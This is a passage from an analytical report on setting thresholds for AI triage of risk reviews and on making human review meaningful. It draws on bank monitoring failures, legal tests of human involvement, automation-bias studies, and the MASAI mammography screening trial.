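If the next seriously harmful case comes from the same mix as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The system clears it only if its score is among the lowest ten, which has a 10 in 200, or 5%, chance of happening. In general, with *n* harmful past cases, *m* of which fall below the threshold, the chance that the system clears the next one is at most (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

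The ones added to the numerator and denominator allow for a small sample. With 19 harmful cases, the company can promise a 5% ceiling only by setting the threshold at the lowest score among them, since (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) is 5%. With 18, it can't promise 5% unless it escalates everything. A 1% ceiling requires at least 99 harmful cases.

The method can also account for severity. The company assigns each miss a loss between 0 and 1, perhaps 1 for a danger to children and 0.2 for a leaked email address. It then picks the highest threshold at which (total loss + 1)/(*n* + 1) stays below the ceiling. The guarantee then applies to the average loss.

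Finding the harmful cases is harder than doing the calculation. They need to come from a set of cases that people reviewed regardless of the system's score. If the company uses only the harms that reviewers caught among last year's escalated cases, it will leave out the ones the system missed and make the system look more accurate than it is. At a base rate of 1%, people must review about 1,900 cases to find 19 harmful ones, and more if they overlook some. A company that is about to automate should therefore keep its records from the years when people reviewed everything, because an equally complete set would be more expensive to collect later.

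The 5% ceiling is also an average across kinds of harm, so a system that meets it could still miss most of the harms to children. The company can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, but it then needs at least 19 cases of each kind.

### Why the guarantees fail on new kinds of case

The argument about the 200 places holds only if the next harmful case comes from the same mix as the old ones, so that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the company starts launching AI companions, and the model gives them all low scores. A harmful companion will almost always rank near the bottom and be cleared by the system. The company's paperwork will still show a 5% ceiling, because that figure was correctly calculated from cases that included no companions.

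Calibration and selective prediction can both fail when new products differ from earlier ones. A score that meant 0.25% for last year's products may mean 5% for this year's, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unlike anything in its training data.

The mix of cases can change without any new technology. Product teams learn which descriptions get an instant approval and start to write that way. A supplier updates the underlying model, and all the scores shift a little. If the company knows how the mix has changed, for example that children's products have gone from 5% of cases to 15%, it can give its past cases about children's products more weight and recalculate. It can't do this for a kind of case it has no examples of, so it still needs the separate rules for escalating unfamiliar cases, however carefully it sets the threshold.

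### Cases that never receive a score

These methods also assume that the system scores every case, but TD Bank's system did not. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 as part of a $1.8 billion resolution, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

In its court filing, the Department of Justice (2024) says that the bank's software did not monitor 92% of its transactions by number, or 74% by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth over $18.3 trillion, and some were low-risk while others were not. They included almost all automated transfers between US banks, most cheques and all transfers between the bank's own accounts. The bank had begun to limit what it monitored in 2008 and never systematically reviewed those decisions.

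Staff pointed out the gap several times. In 2012 they proposed scenarios for domestic transfers, which an executive rejected. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that in 2018 the bank lowered its risk rating for these transfers to "medium" without documenting why. In the order, the bank admits only the facts in its guilty plea. When a regulator found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated the transfers low-risk. It later could not find any document explaining the decision.

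The bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, shows that a threshold can be set so high that it almost never triggers an alert. In 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios raised an alert when a personal account received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited each customer to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any thirty days, so an alert was practically impossible. The bank's staff still told its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios. Counting the Zelle alerts the scenarios had raised would have exposed the problem.

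The changes the bank did make mostly kept the number of alerts the same or lowered it. Managers approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if they "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". According to FinCEN, adding all the high-risk countries to the cash-machine scenarios would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. The bank was trying to keep its spending flat, and its managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

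In 2011 the bank had switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. The software raised no alerts on one account into which a money-laundering network paid more than $122 million in cash. The Department of Justice calculates that one of the disabled scenarios would have raised about 161 alerts on that account.

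After another American bank, evidently U.S. Bank, settled with the government in February 2018, a senior TD Bank compliance executive told an internal committee that TD always tested below its thresholds, whereas the other bank had stopped. But TD had effectively stopped too, since it tested the threshold of only one of about forty scenarios from 2018 to 2022.

More testing of that kind would have helped, but it could not have found the largest gap. Below-threshold testing checks the highest-scoring cases that raised no alert, and a transfer that the software never examines has no score. To find such gaps, a company has to check which items on a complete list of its transactions or product changes reached the system. TD Bank made this kind of comparison only when it was replacing its software. In 2023 and 2024, it found that one set of codes in the new system would cover $220 billion more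 in transactions a month than the old one, an increase of 123%.

The two banks' cases are good evidence about how people who control a threshold behave, but they are little evidence about how accurately an AI would triage alerts, because both banks used fixed rules. Staff at both banks noticed the misses, but managers left them unread because reading them would have cost money, and a better model would not have changed that.

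### What US regulators expect of banks' models

U.S. Bank's regulator, the OCC, asked it to have its software tested by someone with no stake in the result. In 2010 the OCC found that the person mainly responsible for the system had also validated it. After that, according to FinCEN, the system's manager wrote each validation and had a colleague sign it, explaining that an outside review would cost "tens of thousands". The manager told the colleague that their signature was enough "until we are forced to go there".

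In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It says that good practice is to validate a model, normally before its first use, then compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as products and customers change. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who are independent of the model and have enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. U.S. Bank's arrangement would not have met the independence part of that definition.

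The guidance has large gaps for anyone using AI to triage. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast, so it doesn't cover a language model that sorts alerts, although regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, which may include simple dollar limits like the ones TD Bank applied to Zelle. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

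A separate proposal would give banks more freedom over how they detect money laundering. Under the rule described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank that had set up a proper programme would generally face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. In deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank used tools such as AI that demonstrate the programme's effectiveness. Banks would still need independent testing, but the testers could not substitute their own judgement for the bank's. FinCEN also shares the industry's doubts about whether model-risk principles should apply to these programmes. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

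If regulators adopt these rules, a bank will have more choice about how to test its AI, but it will still want evidence that the AI works if it hopes to get credit for using it. Results from below the threshold would provide that evidence, but the number of alerts the AI closed would not, because U.S. Bank could have closed any number of alerts while its caps hid the rest.

Regulators also continue to punish monitoring failures. In August 2026, FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, according to Morrison Foerster. A 2018 order had found weaknesses in the firm's automated monitoring of foreign-currency wires. The firm promised to fix them soon, but then failed to properly monitor more than 50,000 further wires worth over $10 billion. FinCEN learned of this only through a later investigation.

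### A procedure for setting and changing the threshold

A company can combine the cost rule with a ceiling on misses, since each covers a weakness in the other. The steps below use the running example.

1. **List what the system doesn't score.** Compare the full list of product changes with the list of cases the system received. Someone should sign for each exclusion, give a reason and set a date to look at it again.
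2. **Estimate the losses.** For each kind of harm, write down a range for *L* that includes losses to outsiders and the rare disaster. If people can't agree on a figure, use one near the top of the range.
3. **Calculate two thresholds.** Get one from the cost rule, after checking the model's calibration, and the other from the ceiling on misses. Use whichever is lower, because it escalates more cases.
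4. **Work out the staffing afterwards.** If the threshold escalates 4,000 cases, and the rules for unfamiliar cases add about 1,500 of the remaining 16,000, the company needs enough reviewers for 5,500. It has enough for 2,000. Executives can then decide to hire people, launch fewer products or accept more misses, but they have to make that choice openly.
5. **Test just below the threshold.** Every quarter, reviewers should fully review a sample of the highest-scoring cleared cases without knowing that the system cleared them. At $2,000 a review and $1 million a harm, these reviews pay for themselves if they find one serious harm in 500 cases. If a sample of 300 turns up three, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the company should lower the threshold.
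6. **Keep a record.** It should give the threshold, the model version, the values of *c*, *h* and *L*, the test results, the price that the threshold implies for a serious harm, the names of those who approved it and any objections.

The company should decide who may change the threshold before anyone wants to change it. It should be easy to change the threshold to send more cases to people and hard to change it to send fewer, which is the opposite of TD Bank's practice.

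| Change | Who may make it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | The head of reviews, immediately | A written reason |
| Raise the threshold | A risk committee with no responsibility for launches or the review budget | The results of recent reviews of cases between the old threshold and the new one |
| Switch off a rule or trigger for a time | The same committee | An expiry date, after which the rule comes back on automatically |
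| Change the model or its instructions | The same committee | A fresh calibration, and a new threshold if the scores have shifted |
| Reduce or stop the testing | The board, or a committee of independent directors | A written explanation, which the outside assessor also receives |

A company can use past reviews to judge whether raising the threshold is safe, because people have already been reviewing the cases it now wants to clear without human review. If they found no serious harm in several thousand of these cases, the committee has good evidence for the change. If they have reviewed only a few dozen, the committee should wait.

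The test results should go directly to the directors. In 2013, U.S. Bank staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the bank's alert caps as a weakness, and the chief compliance officer removed that item. The people who run the reviews can comment on the results but should not be able to edit them.

In some months, more cases will still arrive than the reviewers can handle. A bank has usually already processed the payment by then, but a company that reviews products before launch can delay the launch. The threshold should stay where it is while the queue grows. Product managers will complain about the delay, and executives will learn from their complaints that the company has too few reviewers. Raising the threshold would hide that shortage.

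## Making the human reviewer's decision count

Hiring enough people to review 5,500 cases a year achieves little if they approve whatever the system suggests. The cost rule for setting the threshold assumed that reviewers catch 80% of serious harms, and whether they do depends on how they work. Human review is meaningful when reviewers have the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result from the system's, and sometimes do.

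### Legal tests of human involvement

Lawmakers and regulators have spent years trying to distinguish human decisions from automated ones that a human merely signs. They wrote most of their tests for decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan, so the tests apply to product reviews only by analogy. The tests are still a good guide to what a regulator might ask a company that says its experts reviewed a case.

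Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid the rule by having a person approve every result.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the role of SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, so it didn't matter that bank staff might have been involved. By the same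 reasoning, if a company's reviewers nearly always accept the AI's rating, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

Ignoring Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority's deputy chair said these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as reported in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

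The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and allows such decisions subject to safeguards, where they were previously banned in general, as Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what would make human involvement meaningful. The person should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind its output, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. They must do this before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does spot-checking,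 because some decisions are never checked. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code. In November 2026, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

A company that spot-checks a sample of the 18,000 cases cleared in triage learns something about all of them, but people have reviewed only the sample. So the company should not tell a regulator that its cleared cases had human review.

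The ICO also looked at how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most employers thought their managers made the decisions and the software only supported them. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In one case study, a manager was trained to review everyone but concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In a product review, the neglected cases would be the ones the AI marks low-risk. If experts are supposed to double-check every AI assessment but only glance at the "lows", the company has automated those cases.

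The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set a three-part test for human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer fails any part, the technology has "substantially replaced" human decision-making, and extra duties can apply. An earlier draft also covered technology that merely facilitates a decision. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warned that companies could now escape the rules by having people monitor the technology "in name only". The three-part test should prevent the crudest version of this, provided somebody checks what the reviewers do.

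Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts its main duty on the company that builds a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, that company must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some biometric systems, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Sorting product changes by risk is not one of the listed uses.

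Article 14 also requires builders to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should outweigh it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on the builder for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. That criticism seems right, because a reviewer with forty cases to finish by Friday may be aware of automation bias and still have no time to counter it.

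### How strongly people follow a machine

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments were reliable.

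The missed events are the more worrying result for risk review, because reviewers already find it harder to catch risks that an AI's draft omits than false statements that it contains.

Experts are also swayed by wrong AI suggestions, though less than students are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

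Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

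All these tasks were short and had known answers. Product reviewers may have hours to think, which should help. But they rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. More than half are proposed or enacted laws. Green argues that the vast majority of research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for the algorithms' mistakes onto junior staff. Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

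The demand for evidence is reasonable. A company can meet it before launch by testing its own reviewers on cases with known answers, and can show the results to its regulator or outside assessor. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, because their performance varies greatly with the task and with what they know.

The best evidence that results vary when people work with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding AI improved on people's performance when they were better at the task than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better.

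*AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps this kind of analysis up to date by using AI agents to find new papers, extract their results and add them to the total. In October 2026, combining a person with AI still performed 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52) worse than using the better of the two alone, even though the AI in recent experiments is presumably stronger.

These averages don't mean human review is useless. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did better than people working alone. And in triage, the AI and the reviewer mostly divide the work rather than share it, since the AI alone decides the cases it clears. But the results suggest that a reviewer who sees only the form the AI saw and the AI's opinion of it may add little or even do harm. Reviewers are more likely to help when they know something the AI doesn't, for instance from trying the prototype or speaking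 to its engineers.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers may lose the ability to spot the AI's mistakes. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to help find growths in the bowel but still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, a six-point drop among experienced doctors within months is a reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere.

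A study of airline pilots suggests that mental skills are especially likely to fade when people rely on automation, and risk review consists almost entirely of mental work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising that an instrument had failed.

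New reviewers may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. Reviewers used to learn from thousands of ordinary cases. If the AI clears those, new reviewers will see only unusual cases and have little idea what a normal one looks like.

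A company can counter this by giving each reviewer some ordinary cases to assess without AI, perhaps one in ten. The results also show whether reviewers' unaided catch rate is falling. These assessments take time, and an executive looking for savings will see them as duplicated work.

### Cigna's doctors and Allegheny County's call screeners

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis was one that Cigna accepted for a given test or procedure. If it was not, the system prepared a denial for a Cigna doctor to sign. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors could sign off fifty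 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening a patient's file.

Issuing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours, while spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The company would have needed many more doctors to consider these claims individually, and anyone who knew how many doctors and denials there were could have worked this out.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple software that matches codes and doesn't use AI, that it covers a limited set of low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays most of the claims it checks. Cigna also said the check never denies anyone care because it happens after treatment. But a patient can still end up with the bill. If matching codes is enough to decide these claims, Cigna had a reasonable argument for automating them openly, but that argument doesn't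 explain why each denial had a doctor's signature.

Several states have since passed laws about such denials, amid similar complaints about other insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and has barred insurers from leaving that decision to AI. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, more directly addresses what Cigna's doctors reportedly did. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could still have a doctor spend only a few seconds on each claim, and this might go unnoticed unless someone asked for the logs.

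The child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better results. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to investigate. Since 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimates how likely a court is to later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

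For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The screeners did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to other information about the family.

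This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work and the errors were accidental. However, a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the software should have produced, and the correct score may itself have been a poor guide to the danger to the child. Screeners also followed some of the wrong scores.

Most companies would say either arrangement has "a human in the loop", and both groups of reviewers had the formal power to disagree with the software. Cigna's doctors reportedly saw a batch of prepared denials and a button. The screeners had information the software lacked, since they had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed, and they expected to make a separate judgement about each family.

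### Does triage catch more harm than reading everything?

The invented company has 200 seriously harmful cases among its 20,000. Suppose reviewers who see every case catch 80% of the harmful ones, or 160. Triage at 95% sensitivity sends them 190 of the harmful cases. If they still catch 80% of those, they catch 152. If they start to defer to the AI's list of risks and their catch rate falls to 60%, they catch 114.

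| How the company reviews its cases | Harmful cases people see | Catch rate | Harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Triage, reviewers no better or worse | 190 | 80% | 152 |
| Triage, reviewers defer to the AI | 190 | 60% | 114 |
| Triage, reviewers focus better | 190 | 90% | 171 |

To get the share of all serious harms that the whole process catches, multiply the AI's sensitivity by the reviewers' catch rate. In the third row that is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, though the company could truthfully advertise a system with 95% sensitivity. Improving the AI alone could raise the share only to 60%, because even if it escalated all 200 harmful cases, the reviewers would catch only 120.

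If *s* is the triage system's sensitivity and *h* is the reviewers' catch rate when they see everything, triage catches more harm than full review only if the reviewers' catch rate on the cases they still see is above *h*/*s*. Here that threshold is 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. At 80% sensitivity it would be 100%, so even perfect reviewers could only match full review.

Focus could plausibly raise the catch rate that much, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Triage at 95% sensitivity raises the share of harmful cases in the reviewers' queue from 1% to 9.5%. If this reduced the reviewers' misses in the same proportion as in the experiment, from 20%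 to about 11%, they would catch roughly 170 harms, more than they would without triage.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found, however, that most of the effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. Product reviewers work more slowly than people glancing at a picture, and they can change their minds, so they may gain less from a more concentrated queue. They will probably gain more from extra time, if the company lets them keep it.

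### Hours per case

Suppose the company starts with 50 reviewers who each have 1,600 hours a year for reviews. That is 80,000 hours, or four hours for each of the 20,000 cases. The table shows what happens when the AI takes over most of the cases and the company then cuts staff.

| Arrangement | Reviewers | Cases they review | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before triage | 50 | 20,000 | 4 |
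| Triage, no staff cuts | 50 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Triage, 80% of reviewers cut | 10 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Triage, 90% of reviewers cut | 5 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Triage, 80% cut, and 5,500 cases escalated | 10 | 5,500 | 2.9 |

An 80% cut can leave reviewers with less time for each difficult case even though the average time per case doubles, because the 2,000 escalated cases are the difficult ones. Suppose those cases used to take ten hours each and the other 18,000 took three hours and twenty minutes, for an average of four hours. After the cut, reviewers have eight hours for each case that used to take ten. To keep the old ten hours, the company would need 20,000 hours of reviewing, or between 12 and 13 people, before anyone audits a cleared case or assesses an ordinary one for practice. A company like Meta that says automation lets its remaining experts concentrate on complex work should be able to produce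 this table with its own figures, including how long complex cases used to take.

AI triage also makes reviewers' work harder, because it removes the easy cases that used to give them a rest between difficult ones. With only contentious cases left, they argue with a product team nearly every day. If managers still judge reviewers by how many cases they close, the fastest way to look productive is to agree with the AI's draft. The company should set targets for reviewers' accuracy on cases with known answers, and set no target for the number of cases they close.

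### Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers should read the form and the supporting facts, then write down a risk rating and the worst harms they can think of, before they open the AI's assessment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them make their own decision first. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

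Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who did so were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This drawback is probably worth accepting in risk review if the company keeps every harm that either the reviewer or the AI identified until someone gives a reason to drop it.

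Escalation also reveals part of the AI's opinion, because reviewers know that it rated most of the cases they receive as high risk. Mixing in some cases the AI cleared, without labelling them, reduces this effect. The company can tell that the rule has broken down if reviewers' first ratings are blank or copied from the last case, or if reviewers who disagree with the AI nearly always change their answer to match it.

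The AI's rating can mislead reviewers most when a separate rule, such as a mandatory trigger, escalated the case. The model may have rated the case low risk, and a busy reviewer who sees that rating may conclude that the trigger was a false alarm.

Planted test cases show whether reviewers catch what they should. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. A company can take a past case that turned out to be harmful, change the names and details, and put it in the queue. Some of these cases should include an AI assessment that misses the main harm, because otherwise the test can't detect automation bias. The company must also ensure that a planted case never leads to a real launch or wastes engineers' time.

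If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted harms, their measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. With fifty cases, the company can detect a fall to 60%, but it can't tell whether reviewers are above or below the 84% at which triage beats full review. Measuring the rate to within four percentage points takes nearly 400 cases, which the company would have to collect over a year or more. If reviewers catch every planted harm but miss similar harms in real cases, they have learned to recognise the tests, or the tests are too easy.

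A minimum time per case prevents reviews as quick as those Cigna's doctors reportedly gave. The minimum should be well below the expected review time, so that reviewers don't treat it as a target, and there should also be a daily limit on cases per reviewer. Time spent doesn't prove that a reviewer thought about the case, because a case can be open on screen while no one is reading it. If many reviews finish just after the minimum, or reviewers approve cases without opening the design documents, the rule is delaying decisions without making reviewers examine the cases.

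Reviewers also need the power to stop a launch. Ideally, the release software should enforce this by keeping a feature from users until the reviewer has signed off. A veto that exists only in a policy document is easy to forget when a launch date is close. Executives may need a way to overrule a reviewer, but they should do it in writing, under their own names, and the directors should see a list of these decisions. The veto has failed if products launch while their reviews are still open, or if executives overrule nearly every objection. A year in which no reviewer delayed a launch is also suspicious, because 2,000 escalated cases should include some that were not ready.

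Reviewers can use that power more safely if they are independent of the product team. Someone outside the team should assign the reviewers and set their pay and promotion, and reviewers should not move straight to a job on a product they have just approved. A team that can choose its reviewer will soon learn who is lenient. The company can look for leniency by comparing approval rates between reviewers with similar cases, and by checking whether approvals rise in the last week before a deadline. It should also check whether reviewers who object often get fewer important cases or leave sooner than their colleagues, because other reviewers will notice if they do.

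### Why an override rate proves little

Companies like to report how often their reviewers change the AI's result as evidence that the reviewers are independent. Guidance from ADGM, an international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, recommends tracking how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and flagging routine agreement. Such tracking is useful as a warning. If reviewers never disagree with the AI in several thousand cases, someone should find out why, and after the SCHUFA ruling a European court might well treat those decisions as automated.

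A healthy-looking override rate is not evidence of good review. Suppose the AI makes recommendations in 1,000 cases and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each change 100 recommendations, so both have an override rate of 10%. The first changes exactly the 100 wrong ones, which leaves no mistakes. The second changes 100 correct ones and none of the wrong ones, which leaves 200 mistakes.

The right override rate also depends on how accurate the AI is and on what counts as an override. If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 2% of them, which a critic could mistake for rubber-stamping. In triage, most escalated cases are false alarms. Of the 2,000 cases that the 95% system escalates, 1,810 are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would lower the AI's "high" rating in 90.5% of them. A reviewer who approved all 2,000 cases without reading them would have an override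 rate of 100%, because each approval would go against a "high" rating.

A company should therefore use cases with known answers to measure and report how often reviewers correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they accept its recommendation when it is right. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the good reviewer scores 100% on both measures. The bad reviewer corrects none of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 100 of its 900 correct recommendations.

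## What medical screening shows about AI triage

Companies have few cases with known answers on which to test their reviewers, because they rarely follow a product for years to find out what harm it did. Medical screening programmes, by contrast, take much the same images of everyone, and biopsies and cancer registers later show who had the disease. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different ways of reading the images, so that the groups differ only by chance. Medicine therefore offers the best evidence on whether AI triage works, although in its largest trial a person still read every image.

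### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with using AI to determine how many radiologists would read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of the two methods.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which AI software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images before switching the marks on. In 368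 cases the software produced no score, and examinations it failed to process got the standard two readings. At TD Bank, by contrast, transfers that the software never scored got no scrutiny.

| | AI process | Standard process |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
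| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI process needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms.

The last row shows the trial's main measure, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. They are the closest medical equivalent of a missed case. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI process if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The AI rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the process met that criterion. The difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be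 due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases".

The AI process also had higher sensitivity, finding 338 of the 420 cancers in its group (80.5%), while the standard process found 262 of 355 (73.8%). Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that the standard group's next screening would find. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led only to needless treatment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

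A radiologist still read every scan, including those that scored 1. MASAI therefore tested whether low-risk cases can safely get less human attention, and provides no evidence that they can safely get none. The effect of the triage also can't be separated from the effect of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

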